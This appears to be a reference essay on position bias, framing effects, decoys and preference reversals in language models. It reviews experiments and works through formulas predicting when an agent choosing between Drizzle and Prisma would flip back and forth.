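- "Which library is better for this project, Drizzle or Prisma?"
- "Which library is worse for this project, Drizzle or Prisma?"

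A model that answers "Drizzle" to both questions has contradicted itself. But if the order of the options is fixed, a model that always names the first option would also answer "Drizzle" twice. An experimenter has to ask both questions in both orders to separate position bias from the effect of the question.

Ahn and Yin (2025), in *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, gave six models problems with four or five candidate answers each, then asked in separate prompts which answers were correct and which were incorrect. On one problem with options A to E, GPT-4 named C as the only correct answer, then listed C, D and E as the incorrect ones.

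Their score compares the set of candidates that the model called correct with the set that it left off its list of incorrect ones. It is 1 minus the F1 score, a standard measure of overlap, so identical sets score 0 and sets with nothing in common score 1. In the example, the sets are {C} and {A, B}, and the score is 1. Omissions also raise the score, so it is not a rate of contradiction. If GPT-4 had listed A, B and D as incorrect, it would only have left out E, but the sets {C} and {C, E} would still score 0.33.

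The scores, averaged over three sets of math problems, ranged from 0.40 for GPT-4 to 0.80 for Llama-3-8B. Ahn and Yin repeated the test five times, and the averages varied by less than a percentage point, but individual answers could still have been noisy. Stronger evidence against noise is that Llama-3 and Falcon had high scores even though their answers varied little between runs. Replacing "correct" with "right" or "appropriate", and rewording the opposite question to match, never changed a score by more than 10 points.

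Some of the inconsistency seems to come from trouble with negation. When Ahn and Yin added a sentence explaining that incorrect options are those that differ from the correct ones, GPT-4 became more consistent. They also found that models with higher scores made more errors on a separate test of negation, with a correlation of 0.67, but six models are too few to establish a link. If a model misinterprets "incorrect", its two answers can conflict even if it evaluates the options the same way both times.

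A single comparative word can have a similar effect. In *More or Less Wrong*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) wrote 300 small arithmetic problems about how much time or money two people had spent. The model had to state whether the second person's total was more than, less than or equal to the first's. Some prompts were neutral. Others contained one of the three answer words, either in a direct question ("Did Person A spend more...") or in a hint ("Person A often spends more...").

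For each answer word, Shafiei and colleagues calculated a directional error rate, which for "more" is

wrong answers of "more" ÷ all problems for which "more" is wrong.

Even with neutral prompts, this ranged from 26% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 93% for the smallest Qwen model. Adding "more" to the prompt raised it further for most models, and "less" had the corresponding effect. The change was largest for "equal", which the models rarely gave as a wrong answer to neutral prompts. With "equal" in the prompt, the error rate was as high as 94%. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 were more resistant than the small models, and letting a model write out its reasoning first also helped.

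The models ran at temperature 0, which suppressed most of the noise. The direct questions are fair rewordings because all three answers remain available. The hints are not fair rewordings because they add a claim about someone's habits, which a model unsure of its arithmetic might reasonably give some weight. It is also uncertain how far the result applies to preferences. These problems have right answers, so a model that can do the sums has no reason to follow the cue, but a model choosing between two libraries that both work has no single right answer to rely on.

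### Choosing and pricing

The preference reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic found in people also come from a change of question. Take two bets, one with a 90% chance of $10 and the other with a 30% chance of $30, both worth $9 on average. An experimenter can ask:

- "Which of these two bets would you rather play?"
- "What is the lowest price at which you would sell each bet?"

In a preregistered 2026 experiment, still a work in progress, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 answered questions like these about 28 pairs of bets. The choice and the two prices came from separate calls with no shared memory. Each model answered each question ten times, in three prompt formats and at its lowest and highest reasoning settings. The experimenter balanced the order in which the bets appeared.

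Let p be the share of answers that choose the safer bet, and q the probability that a randomly drawn price for the safer bet is higher than one for the riskier bet, with ties split evenly. If the draws are independent, choice and price disagree with probability

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.35, this comes to 0.59. But a model that chooses and prices at random would score 0.5, so the experimenter also calculated a minimum. The choices and prices must disagree at least |p − q| of the time, however they are paired. This minimum is 0.45 in the example and 0 for the random model.

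In the main prompt format, the average disagreement was 48.4% at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. The minimums were 34.2% and 27.1%, so random pairing can't explain most of the disagreement, although with only ten answers per question, chance differences between p and q will have inflated the minimums somewhat. In most disagreements, the model chose the safer bet but put the higher price on the riskier one, the same pattern seen in people. Disagreement was low in control pairs where one bet was clearly better.

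The experimenter lists several limits. A higher reasoning setting changes several things about a model, usually including the length of its answers, so the improvement may not come from reasoning alone. The models may also have learned the pattern from published studies of these same bets. Because every call was separate, we don't know whether a model would contradict itself within a single conversation.

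A contradiction between two answers is weaker evidence of framing sensitivity when the questions differ in more than wording. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared models' responses to general statements with their choices in concrete cases. One prompt asks whether people put physical attractiveness above financial success when they choose a partner. Another tells the model that it is Peter, who earns $80,000 a year, and has him choose between an average-looking woman who earns $90,000 and a very attractive one who earns $70,000. The rates at which GPT-4.1 endorsed a principle and acted on it differed by an average of 37 percentage points, and the average difference for Gemini 2.0 Flash was 36 points. But the second prompt adds incomes and a role to play, and a belief about what most people do doesn't commit Peter to doing the same. These results show sensitivity to context,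 which is often appropriate, more than sensitivity to framing.

### Adding a third option

The last manipulation keeps the original options and the question but adds an option that should make no difference. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 act as recruiters. In one of their prompts, the model has to hire a nurse, and two kinds of experience are equally important:

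| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 years | 6 years |
| B | 6 years | 3 years |
| C (second prompt only) | 2 years | 5 years |

C has less experience than A in both areas, but more than B in patient care. No recruiter should hire C while A is available, and C's record contains no information about A or B. If adding C makes the model more likely to choose A, this is the *decoy effect*, which psychologists also call the attraction effect.

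The effect violates two principles of choice theory. *Regularity* requires that adding an option never makes an existing option more likely to be chosen:

P(A from {A, B, C}) ≤ P(A from {A, B}).

*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* is stricter than regularity. It requires the odds between A and B to stay the same when C is added. Suppose a model picks A and B 50% of the time each, and after C is added it picks C 10% of the time. Independence then requires 45% each for A and B. A split of 50% to 40% would violate independence but not regularity, and a split of 60% to 30% would violate both.

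Valkanova and Yordanov measured the effect as the increase in the probability of choosing A, so every positive result also violates regularity. They found a positive effect for all six occupations with GPT-3.5 and for five of the six with GPT-4. The exception was mechanical engineer, where the effect appeared once they gave the decoy the same degree as A. The effect was larger on average for GPT-4, and warning the models about decoys didn't remove it.

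The decoy study has one of the cleaner designs because the descriptions of A and B stay the same when the decoy is added. The experimenters averaged the results over every order of the candidates, took 600 answers from GPT-4 in each condition and read GPT-3.5's probabilities directly from the model. The results show that the decoy effect can occur in a language model, but not how strong it is in current ones, because both models are now obsolete.

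### Which changes can happen by accident

Some of these changes could occur by accident between two steps of an agent's run. When Codex compacts a long history, for example, the new text may describe the same test results in different words. The closest comparison is FRAGILE's neutral paraphrases, which changed 11% to 23% of the small models' choices. A summary can also omit facts, so if the agent then changes its choice, the cause may be missing information rather than framing.

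The question can also change during an ordinary workflow. An agent might pick a library while planning, look for faults in its choice during a review, and later score each candidate for a comparison table. These steps resemble the tests that ask opposite questions and those that compare choosing with pricing.

Decoys can also appear by accident. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that a candidate's old CV, if still on file, can act as a decoy for the current one. Similarly, a refreshed search might list an outdated version of Prisma beside the current one and make Prisma look better. They also found some, less consistent, evidence that a superior candidate who was ineligible for lack of a work permit could still influence the choice. The equivalent for an agent would be a library that its project's licence rules forbid.

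FRAGILE's slanted rewrites are less likely to arise by accident, since each one favours the option the model had rejected. An accidental slant would sometimes favour the option the model had chosen, so it should cause fewer switches than the benchmark's rewrites do. Consistently favouring the rejected option requires a writer who wants it to be chosen, such as a vendor describing its own product.

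A reversal also requires a later change in the prompt that brings the agent back to its first choice. A compaction summary normally stays in place until the next compaction, so it may cause a switch without a return. A list that the agent fetches again at every search could cause both by gaining a decoy and then losing it. Even then, the agent might switch less readily than the models in these experiments, because most of the experiments used separate prompts. Gu and colleagues recommend a fresh session for each question because, within one conversation, a model often gives answers consistent with its earlier ones.

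## Whether a flip shows indifference or a distorted preference

Suppose a model picks whichever of Drizzle and Prisma comes first on the list. It may have no preference, in which case the order only breaks a tie. Or it may slightly prefer Prisma, and the order overrides that preference whenever Drizzle comes first. Both cases produce the same answers in a swap test, so measuring the flip rate doesn't distinguish them.

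### Picking "A" when "equal" isn't allowed

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) favour the tie-breaking explanation in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which the model would prefer. The prompt allowed only "A" or "B", so a model with no preference still had to pick a letter, and it could pick at random or pick the same one every time. According to this *indifference hypothesis*, a model that answers "A" in both orders has no preference, and the letter stands in for the missing answer "equal".

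Two models' answers on close pairs fit the hypothesis. In a sample of pairs that neither outcome clearly won, GPT-4o often favoured "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". GPT-4o was also asked to choose between a car and a sum of money. At $3,000 it answered "A" in both orders, so its choice flipped. It chose the money in both orders at $10,000 and the car in both orders at $1,000, so it clearly had a preference when the gap was large.

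The example doesn't show that GPT-4o was indifferent at $3,000, though. If GPT-4o valued the car at exactly $3,000, it should choose $3,100 over the car. If it still answered "A" in both orders at $3,100 and again at $4,000, its bias toward "A" would be overriding small preferences as well as breaking ties. The example doesn't test any amounts between $3,000 and $10,000, so we can't tell whether this happens.

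The main evidence is statistical. Mazeika and colleagues give each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and model the choice between outcomes x and y as

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the gap in utilities into a probability. They estimated these numbers from part of a model's choices and used them to predict the rest. Across a wide range of models, the predictions were markedly better with *order averaging*, which combines the answers from both orders and so turns "always A" into a 50–50 split. They call this strong evidence that a constant letter expresses indifference.

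But order averaging should also improve predictions if flips reflect distorted preferences. A constant pull towards one position largely cancels out in the average, whether the model is indifferent or has a small preference that the pull outweighs. The better predictions therefore show that the models have preferences that averaging can recover, but not that the models are indifferent on the pairs they flip.

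Mazeika and colleagues also claim that flips become rare in larger models, because they found that larger models chose the same outcome more consistently across orders and repeated samples. This is plausible for a list of 500 outcomes with very different stakes, where a capable model will find few pairs close. But we can infer little from it about the close pairs that remain, and even GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet flipped on some of those.

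### Preferences that the order overrides

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, argue that order can make a model choose an option that it disprefers. Their method compares answers at two temperatures. Let P₀(a) be the share of choices that go to option a at temperature 0, when the model sees both orders equally often, and P₁(a) the same share at temperature 1. Then

- a preference for a is *robust* if P₀(a) ≈ 1 and P₁(a) > 0.5;
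- it is *fragile* if P₀(a) ≈ 0.5 and P₁(a) > 0.5;
- the model is *indifferent* if P₀(a) ≈ 0.5 and P₁(a) = 0.5.

They illustrate the idea with a chooser that values a at 5 and b at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. Without noise, the chooser picks a when a comes first (5.2 against 5.1) and b when b comes first (5.3 against 5). This flip looks like indifference. With a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 also added to the first option's value, the chooser picks a in 62.5% of trials when a comes first and b in 87.5% when b comes first. Averaged over both orders, the chooser picks b 62.5% of the time, which reveals the preference that the position bonus had hidden.

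Yin and colleagues asked three small models which of two colours was better for a child's room, and which of two résumés belonged to the stronger candidate. They sorted the colours and résumés into four tiers of quality and compared options within a tier. The table shows how often the models chose the first-listed option at temperature 1. It includes a later run of the colour test on Claude Sonnet 4.

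| Model and material | Top tier | Second tier | Third tier | Bottom tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, colours | 98% | 89% | 31% | 21% |
| GPT-4o-mini, résumés | 100% | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, colours | 73% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, résumés | 63% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, colours | 72% | 86% | 60% | 16% |
| Llama 3 8B, résumés | 82% | 83% | 8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, colours | 91% | 16% | 4% | 2% |

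Every model has a first-position bias for the best options and a last-position bias for the worst. The simplest version of the indifference hypothesis, in which each model has one placeholder answer for all ties, doesn't predict this. (The comparison isn't exact, because Mazeika and colleagues labelled the options "A" and "B", whereas the colour prompt had no labels. GPT-4o's habit may concern the letter and not the position.)

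The shift resembles a familiar shortcut of taking the first option if it is good enough and otherwise moving on to the next. Under this rule, a model given three poor options should take the last one, but GPT-4o-mini chose the middle of three plain colours every time at temperature 0. Yin and colleagues suggest that models compare each option with a baseline learned in training, but they concede that this doesn't explain the preference for the middle either.

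The test to separate ties from distortions used 24 pairs, one colour pair and one résumé pair for every combination of model and tier, and ran 600 comparisons on each pair at temperature 1. One option won significantly more often in eight of the 12 colour pairs and five of the 12 résumé pairs. Chance alone would produce about one such result across the 24 pairs. The clearest colour result came from Llama 3 8B, which chose hot pink over burgundy 65% of the time. At temperature 0, the same model picked the second colour almost every time, so it chose burgundy whenever hot pink came first.

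This is good evidence that not every flip is a tie. Several features of the design limit how far it goes:

- Yin and colleagues deliberately selected pairs on which neither option won consistently. Their results show that distortion occurs, but not how common it is among ordinary choices.
- "Inferior" here means less often chosen by the model itself. Most of the significant preferences were mild, between 54% and 57%, and nobody checked whether the favoured résumé was actually better.
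- The method assumes that position helps both options equally. If being second helps hot pink more than it helps burgundy, hot pink will win more often overall even if the model is otherwise indifferent.

The pairs without a significant winner are also weaker evidence of indifference than they seem. Four of the seven résumé pairs in this group come from tiers in which position decided at least 99% of the choices. A model that always picks the second résumé will split its choices 50–50 whatever it prefers. Sampling at temperature 1 did not add enough noise to reveal a preference in those cases.

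### Several orderings in one model

Both explanations assume that a model has a single set of preferences. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) instead propose that a model contains several rankings of the same options, each internally consistent, and that each answer comes from one of them.

Voting theorists have long known that a mixture of consistent rankings can look inconsistent. Suppose a model uses three rankings equally often: A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. It then picks A over B two-thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A. Its majority choices form a cycle, even though each ranking is consistent.

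In the mixture model, the probability of choosing option i over option j is

P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^−(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ))].

Here πₖ is the probability that ranking k produces the answer, and θᵢₖ is the score of option i in that ranking. With probability αₖ the choice is a coin toss. Otherwise it depends on the gap between the two options' scores, so an option with a much higher score is nearly always chosen.

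Chawla and colleagues fitted this formula to seven open-weight models on four tasks with 50 items each: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. The number of rankings varied widely by model and task. Gemma 4 31B needed one for the car dilemmas but the equivalent of about three for the jokes, while Qwen 3.6 35B needed about three for the dilemmas and one for the jokes.

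To check that the extra rankings weren't fitting noise, they held back all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most cases, the mixture predicted them at least as well as a single ranking did. The gains were largest for half-lives and the car dilemmas, and small or absent for city populations and jokes. Since five of the seven models appeared to use more than one ranking of jokes, finding several rankings in a dataset doesn't guarantee that they help predict new choices.

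A separate ranking also may not reflect a separate set of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest American city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues describe this as structured confusion. They acknowledge that errors correlated across items could look like a mixture of rankings, and that they have no independent evidence, such as from the models' reasoning, that the rankings exist.

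They also tested directly whether one ranking plus noise could explain the choices. Their criterion was that if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Nearly all the datasets violated this more than the null model allowed. The violations remained when the prompt and option order were fixed, so order effects are not the source of this inconsistency.

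However, choices generated from a single ranking of average utilities can still violate the criterion. The criterion holds when the noise is the same for every item, but the formula in *Utility Engineering* gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose three options have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, where the first two hardly vary and the third has a standard deviation of 5. The first almost always beats the second but beats the third only about 66% of the time, which violates the criterion.

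A mixture of rankings also doesn't explain position flips by itself. With only Drizzle and Prisma to compare, drawing one of two rankings at random looks exactly like noise, but the flips that Shaik and colleagues found at temperature 0 were not noise. A mixture could explain them only if the listing order influenced which ranking the model uses. Listing a feature first might make one set of priorities more prominent, but Chawla and colleagues did not fit a model of this kind.

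### Tests of a single stable ordering

Other experimenters have tested *transitivity*, the absence of preference cycles. A stable ranking implies transitive choices, but transitive choices don't imply a stable ranking.

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, collected 60,000 choices between gambles from ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. They tested whether the choices fitted a single ranking and, separately, a mixture of rankings. They found substantial evidence of a violation in only 11 instances, all in versions trained for chat or to follow instructions. However, they combined both orders of each pair before testing, so a model that always picked the first gamble would split 50–50 on every pair, which would not count as a violation.

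In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) kept the results for each order separate. Their prompts described two wrongs, such as cheating strangers at cards and swerving to run over a squirrel, and asked which was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven moral principles. The experiment covered all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices for each of five models. The researchers read the probabilities that each model assigned to "1" and "2" as its first token, rather than sampling answers.

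In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's choices fitted a single ranking in the weak sense that it favoured the higher-ranked wrong at least half the time on every pair. Only eight sets met a 90% threshold, six of them from GPT-5.2.

Mixtures did worse, with 13 of 60 sets meeting the condition that a mixture requires. For example, if a model drawing from a mixture of rankings picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, at least 80% of its draws must come from rankings that put A above B and B above C, so it must pick A over C at least 80% of the time. Every mixture that Chawla and colleagues' formula can describe meets this condition. The other 47 sets can't come exactly from such a mixture, though a mixture might still predict them better than one ranking does. The two studies also used different tasks and mostly different models, and Wasson and colleagues turned off reasoning,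 which may matter.

The pass rates greatly understate the effect of order. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity, reversing the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking or the violations. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm fell from the worst wrong to the second least bad. So a set can pass the test for a single ranking in both orders and still yield a different ranking in each.

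Averaging hid this instability. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models fitted a single ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the 12 sets. Averaging across orders can similarly produce a clear preference that the model doesn't follow in either order. But these averages also combined six levels of severity with different descriptions, so order accounts for only part of the discrepancy.

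Wasson and colleagues found that 40% of sets of seven principles failed, while Mazeika and colleagues found cycles in fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples in the largest models. These results may be compatible because the measures are very different. Seven principles contain 35 triples, and a single cycle makes the whole set fail. If each triple had an independent 1% chance of a cycle, about 30% of sets would fail.

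### Counting the position as part of the option

A defender of the models could reply that a flip is no inconsistency at all. "Drizzle when listed first" and "Drizzle when listed second" are different options on this view, so a model can value them differently. With the numbers from Yin and colleagues' example, the utilities might be:

| Option | Utility |
|---|---|
| Prisma, listed first | 5.3 |
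| Drizzle, listed first | 5.2 |
| Prisma, listed second | 5.1 |
| Drizzle, listed second | 5.0 |

The model picks Drizzle when Drizzle comes first, because 5.2 is higher than 5.1, and Prisma when Prisma comes first, because 5.3 is higher than 5.0. Both choices maximise the same utility function, and the ranking in the table contains no cycle.

The reply that a library listed first is a different option from the same library listed second is formally correct, but it requires the listing order to matter to what is chosen. Order does matter in this way to a conference speaker, who may reasonably prefer the opening slot because speaking first is part of what she gets. But a software library such as Drizzle installs the same files wherever its name appeared in the list, so it is the same option in either position, even if the order is informative.

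Without some such restriction, no pair of choices could ever be inconsistent, because if position can distinguish options, so can the font, the wording of the question or the time of day. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes saw the same danger in treating each moment's choice as evidence of a new ranking. Tversky and Kahneman's standard is a useful limit here, since it treats two descriptions as the same problem if the chooser would see them that way on reflection. A coding agent whose task is to get a database working has no reason to treat the two lists as different problems.

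If the reply is right, an agent that can switch can go back and forth without benefiting the user. Suppose the agent is using Drizzle and the list is reshuffled so that Prisma comes first. Moving to Prisma looks like a gain of 0.3, and after another reshuffle, moving back looks like a gain of 0.1. If the disutility of each rewrite is smaller than the gain, both moves are improvements by the agent's own utilities, yet the user has gone through two rewrites and has the same Drizzle project as before. The reply makes the agent consistent by attributing to it a goal that the user doesn't share.

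### What a reversal loses in each case

If the agent is indifferent because the two libraries are equally good, going from Drizzle to Prisma and back wastes only the effort of switching. If the agent has a fragile preference for Prisma, it also ends up with Drizzle, which it likes less. If Prisma is better by an amount d, measured on the same scale as the effort, the agent loses d plus the effort of both switches compared with choosing Prisma at the start. When a reversal ends on Prisma, the agent loses only the effort of switching.

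The size of d depends on how strong the position bias is. A weak bias only matters for close pairs, so the agent loses at most a little quality each time. A strong bias can hide a large difference. In the résumé results, some models picked the second candidate 100% of the time even at temperature 1, which suggests that strong biases exist.

These losses are measured by the agent's own preferences, which may not match its user's interests. A model can be indifferent because it knows too little about the libraries, and a tie-break may then still leave the user with a worse one. If the model mixes several rankings, Drizzle may rank higher in one and Prisma in another. The model's choices alone then don't settle which library is worse, and someone has to decide which ranking should count.

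## A calculation: when flips add up to A-then-B-then-A

A flip rate compares two choices from separate conversations, but a reversal requires three choices by the same agent. Whether flips become reversals depends on what changes between those choices and on what the agent can see of its past. The calculation below, which is original to this reference, combines parts of published models to make these conditions explicit. Its results are predictions that experiments still need to test.

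### A formula for one choice

Call Drizzle A and Prisma B. The probability that the agent picks A is

P(A) = σ(d + b·x + h·m), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

- d is A's advantage in appeal, which is negative if the agent prefers B.
- b is the pull of the first slot, which is negative if the agent favours the last one. x is +1 when A comes first and −1 when it comes second.
- h is the pull of a visible earlier choice. m is +1 if the prompt shows that the agent holds A, −1 if it holds B, and 0 if the prompt shows neither.

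The function σ turns the sum into a probability. A sum of 0 gives 50%, a sum of 2 gives 88%, and a sum of −2 gives 12%.

The first two terms come from a standard model of paired comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model of 1952 gives each item a strength and sets the odds of A over B equal to the ratio of their strengths. In 1977, R. R. Davidson and R. J. Beaver added a factor γ that multiplies the strength of whichever item comes first, like home advantage in sport. Taking logarithms turns the ratio of strengths into d and the factor γ into b. In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) fitted this version to 21 language-model judges, using over 410,000 judgments that covered both orders. The fitted b differed widely between judges in both sign and size.

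The third term also has a precedent in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026), where three language models played economic games over several rounds. The paper's formula for each choice includes a "repetition bias", which raises or lowers the score of whatever action the model took in the previous round. With only two options, this has the same effect as h·m. The games provide little evidence about how large h is for a coding agent, because repeating a contribution of tokens is a different kind of choice from keeping a library.

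Without sampling noise, the agent picks A whenever the sum is positive. When the earlier choice is hidden, the pair flips only if |b| > |d|, as in the *BayesJudge* model.

Data from *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) fit this condition. The paper compares JEV, a model that assigns a probability to each pairwise choice, with language models on political science data. Swapping the order changed JEV's choice on 36.6% of pairs when its probability for that choice was below 0.5, but on only 1.4% when the probability was between 0.7 and 0.85. None of the 12,103 pairs with a probability above 0.95 flipped.

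The same data suggest that b is not constant. If it were, position would shift a probability of about 0.9 roughly half as much as one of about 0.78, but the measured shift was 70% smaller for the 0.9 group. The swap tests also found that the effect of position varies with the task. So b here means the effect of position on one pair and question, which may differ from a judge's average.

### When the order changes between decisions

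If there is no noise, the agent can't see its earlier choice, and the list stays in the same order, then the sum is the same at every decision and so is the choice. The agent never reverses, however large the position bias b is, though the bias can still make the first choice worse.

Suppose that the order swaps with probability r between one decision and the next, independently each time. On a pair that flips, the choice changes exactly when the order does, so a reversal in three decisions requires two swaps in a row, which happens with probability r². If a fraction f of all pairs flip, the share of pairs that reverse is f·r².

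This case applies to the flip rates that Shaik and colleagues measured for Qwen3-4B (31.5%) and Qwen3-1.7B (50.4%), because noise changed none of those judges' verdicts in the control. The result r² holds whether the position a judge favours stays the same throughout or varies from pair to pair.

| Chance of a swap between decisions | Flipping pairs that reverse | All pairs, flip rate 31.5% | All pairs, flip rate 50.4% |
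|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 7.9% | 12.6% |
| 1 | 100% | 31.5% | 50.4% |

The row for 0.5 describes a list that a program reshuffles at random before every decision. Even then, most flipping pairs show no reversal over three decisions.

Longer runs are much worse. With random reshuffling, the agent's choices on a flipping pair are a series of fair coin tosses, and n decisions can produce 2^n equally likely sequences. The agent avoids returning to an option it has abandoned only if it changes at most once. Two sequences contain no change (all A or all B), and 2(n − 1) contain exactly one, which makes 2n in total. The probability of at least one return is therefore

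1 − 2n/2^n = 1 − n/2^(n−1).

The chance that a flipping pair shows a return is 25% over three decisions, 69% over five and 98% over ten. After ten decisions, the share of all pairs with a return is therefore almost equal to the flip rate. Returns appear much more slowly when the list order rarely changes. With a 10% chance of a swap between decisions, only about 23% of flipping pairs show a return within ten decisions.

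### What noise alone produces

An agent with no position bias can also reverse, simply because each answer is a random draw. If every draw gives A with probability p, then A, B, A has probability p²(1 − p) and B, A, B has probability p(1 − p)². Together they come to

p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p).

At p = 0.9 this is 9%, which is more than the 7.9% that order produces for Qwen3-4B under random reshuffling. At p = 0.6, the rate at which Claude Opus 4.5 picked Drizzle, it would be 24% if each request were an independent draw. A count of reversals is therefore evidence that order matters only after this baseline is subtracted.

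An experimenter can estimate the baseline by running each prompt twice and halving the rate at which the two answers differ. This works because two independent draws disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), exactly twice the reversal rate. It also works for averages over many pairs. For GPT-4 in the study by Shi and colleagues, repeated prompts disagreed at most 6% of the time, so noise would produce reversals in at most 3% of three-decision runs.

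These averages come mostly from a few pairs on which the model's choice varies between runs. In one experiment in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two judges saw each prompt ten times. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdict all ten times on 92.5% of items, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on 76% to 82%. Noise would often reverse an agent's choice on the items with mixed verdicts, but hardly ever on the items where all ten verdicts agreed.

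Fitted values of b don't supply the noise baseline. Cai and colleagues, for example, pooled judgments of answers to many different prompts. A judge that favours one model's answers 70% of the time may be choosing at random on each prompt, or it may always give the same verdict on a given prompt but favour different models on different prompts. The fitted formula is the same in both cases, but only the first judge could reverse its choice if it saw one prompt three times.

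### Order and noise together

Real agents have some of both. Let p₁ be the probability of picking A when A comes first and p₂ the probability when it comes second. Write p̄ for their average and δ for half their difference. If the first list is equally likely to be in either order and the earlier choice stays hidden, the probability of a reversal in three decisions is

p̄(1 − p̄) + δ²(4r² − 1).

The first part is the noise formula with the average probability in place of p. The second accounts for how often the order changes. If p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.3, then p̄ = 0.6 and δ = 0.3. The agent then reverses 15% of the time if the order never changes, 24% if a program reshuffles the list at random, and 51% if the order swaps every time.

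At r = 0.5 the second part is zero, and position bias has the same effect as extra noise. Reshuffling, a standard technique, stops a list from favouring one option across many separate choices. But if an agent can't see its earlier choice, replacing a fixed order with a random one increases reversals whenever p₁ and p₂ differ.

Random reshuffling also makes a preference look weaker than it is. Suppose the preference for A is d = 1 and the position bias is b = 4. Without the bias, the agent would pick A 73% of the time. With it, the agent picks A 99% of the time when A is listed first and 5% of the time when A is listed second, an average of 52%. Cai and colleagues note more generally that averaging the probabilities from both orders is different from removing b. An agent whose list is reshuffled before each choice picks A at the average rate, so it reverses almost as often as if it had no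 preference.

A flip rate by itself doesn't settle how many reversals to expect. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) measured flip rates for four open-weight judges, ranging from 42.1% for a Qwen model to 78.8% for a Gemma model. Independent noise around a stable preference can't push a flip rate above 50%, because 2p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5. The Gemma model must therefore be responding to position. One explanation is that it picks the first answer with probability 0.88 on every pair. Another is that it always flips on 78.8% of pairs and never on the rest. Both fit the flip rate, but they predict different numbers of reversals over three decisions:

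| Explanation of the 78.8% | Order fixed | Order reshuffled at random | Order swapped every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the first answer with probability 0.88 | 11% | 25% | 68% |
| Always flips on some pairs, never on others | 0% | 20% | 79% |

Repeating the prompt in the same order would distinguish between them. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) made this comparison for judges of edited images. For the judge qwen3.5, swapping the order flipped 60.9% of verdicts, while repeating the identical prompt flipped 10.5%. That judge seems closer to the second row, and with a fixed order it should go A-then-B-then-A in only about 5% of three-decision runs.

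### When the incumbent always comes first

So far the order has changed by chance, but an agent's own choices can also determine it. An agent's plan might include the choice "keep Drizzle or move to Prisma". After a switch, the natural wording would be "keep Prisma or move to Drizzle", which again puts the option in use first.

Assume for now that being the incumbent has no pull of its own (h = 0) and that there is no noise. On a flipping pair, the sign of b then decides everything:

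- If the agent has a last-position bias, it picks the challenger. The challenger becomes the incumbent and moves to the front of the next question, so the agent rejects it in turn. The agent switches at every step and reverses in every run of three decisions.
- If it has a first-position bias, it keeps the incumbent every time and never switches. It also never corrects a bad first choice.

On a pair that doesn't flip, the agent moves to the option it prefers and stays there. On a pair that does flip, first-position bias makes the agent switch endlessly if the incumbent is always listed last.

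Biases toward the first and last positions are both common enough to matter. Across the judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test, whichever answer came first won in both orders on 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second did so on 4.2%. An agent with the same biases would keep switching forever on 4.2% of pairs if the incumbent were listed first, and on 15.0% if it were listed last. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a strong last-position bias on news summaries, so listing the incumbent first would be much worse in its case.

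We can't tell from a log of this agent's choices whether position or incumbency is responsible, because x and m are always equal. The sum becomes d + (b + h)·m, so we can infer b + h but not b or h separately. Cai and colleagues similarly prove that a judge's position bias can be separated from its preferences only if the order varies in the right way. The simplest way is to show one pair in both orders. For an agent, the experimenter would have to put the incumbent first in some prompts and last in others.

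### How strong the pull of an earlier choice must be

Suppose now that the prompt shows the earlier choice and that h is positive. The incumbent is most at risk when the agent prefers the challenger and the challenger also has the better slot. The agent still keeps the incumbent if

h > |b| + |d|.

Above this threshold, a noise-free agent never switches after its first choice, however often the list changes.

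It takes less to prevent reversals. The agent can't reverse unless it leaves the option it prefers at some point, and to make it leave, position has to overcome both its preference and the pull of the incumbent. That is impossible if

h > |b| − |d|.

Between the two thresholds, the agent can move from the option it likes less to the one it likes more, but not back, so it switches at most once.

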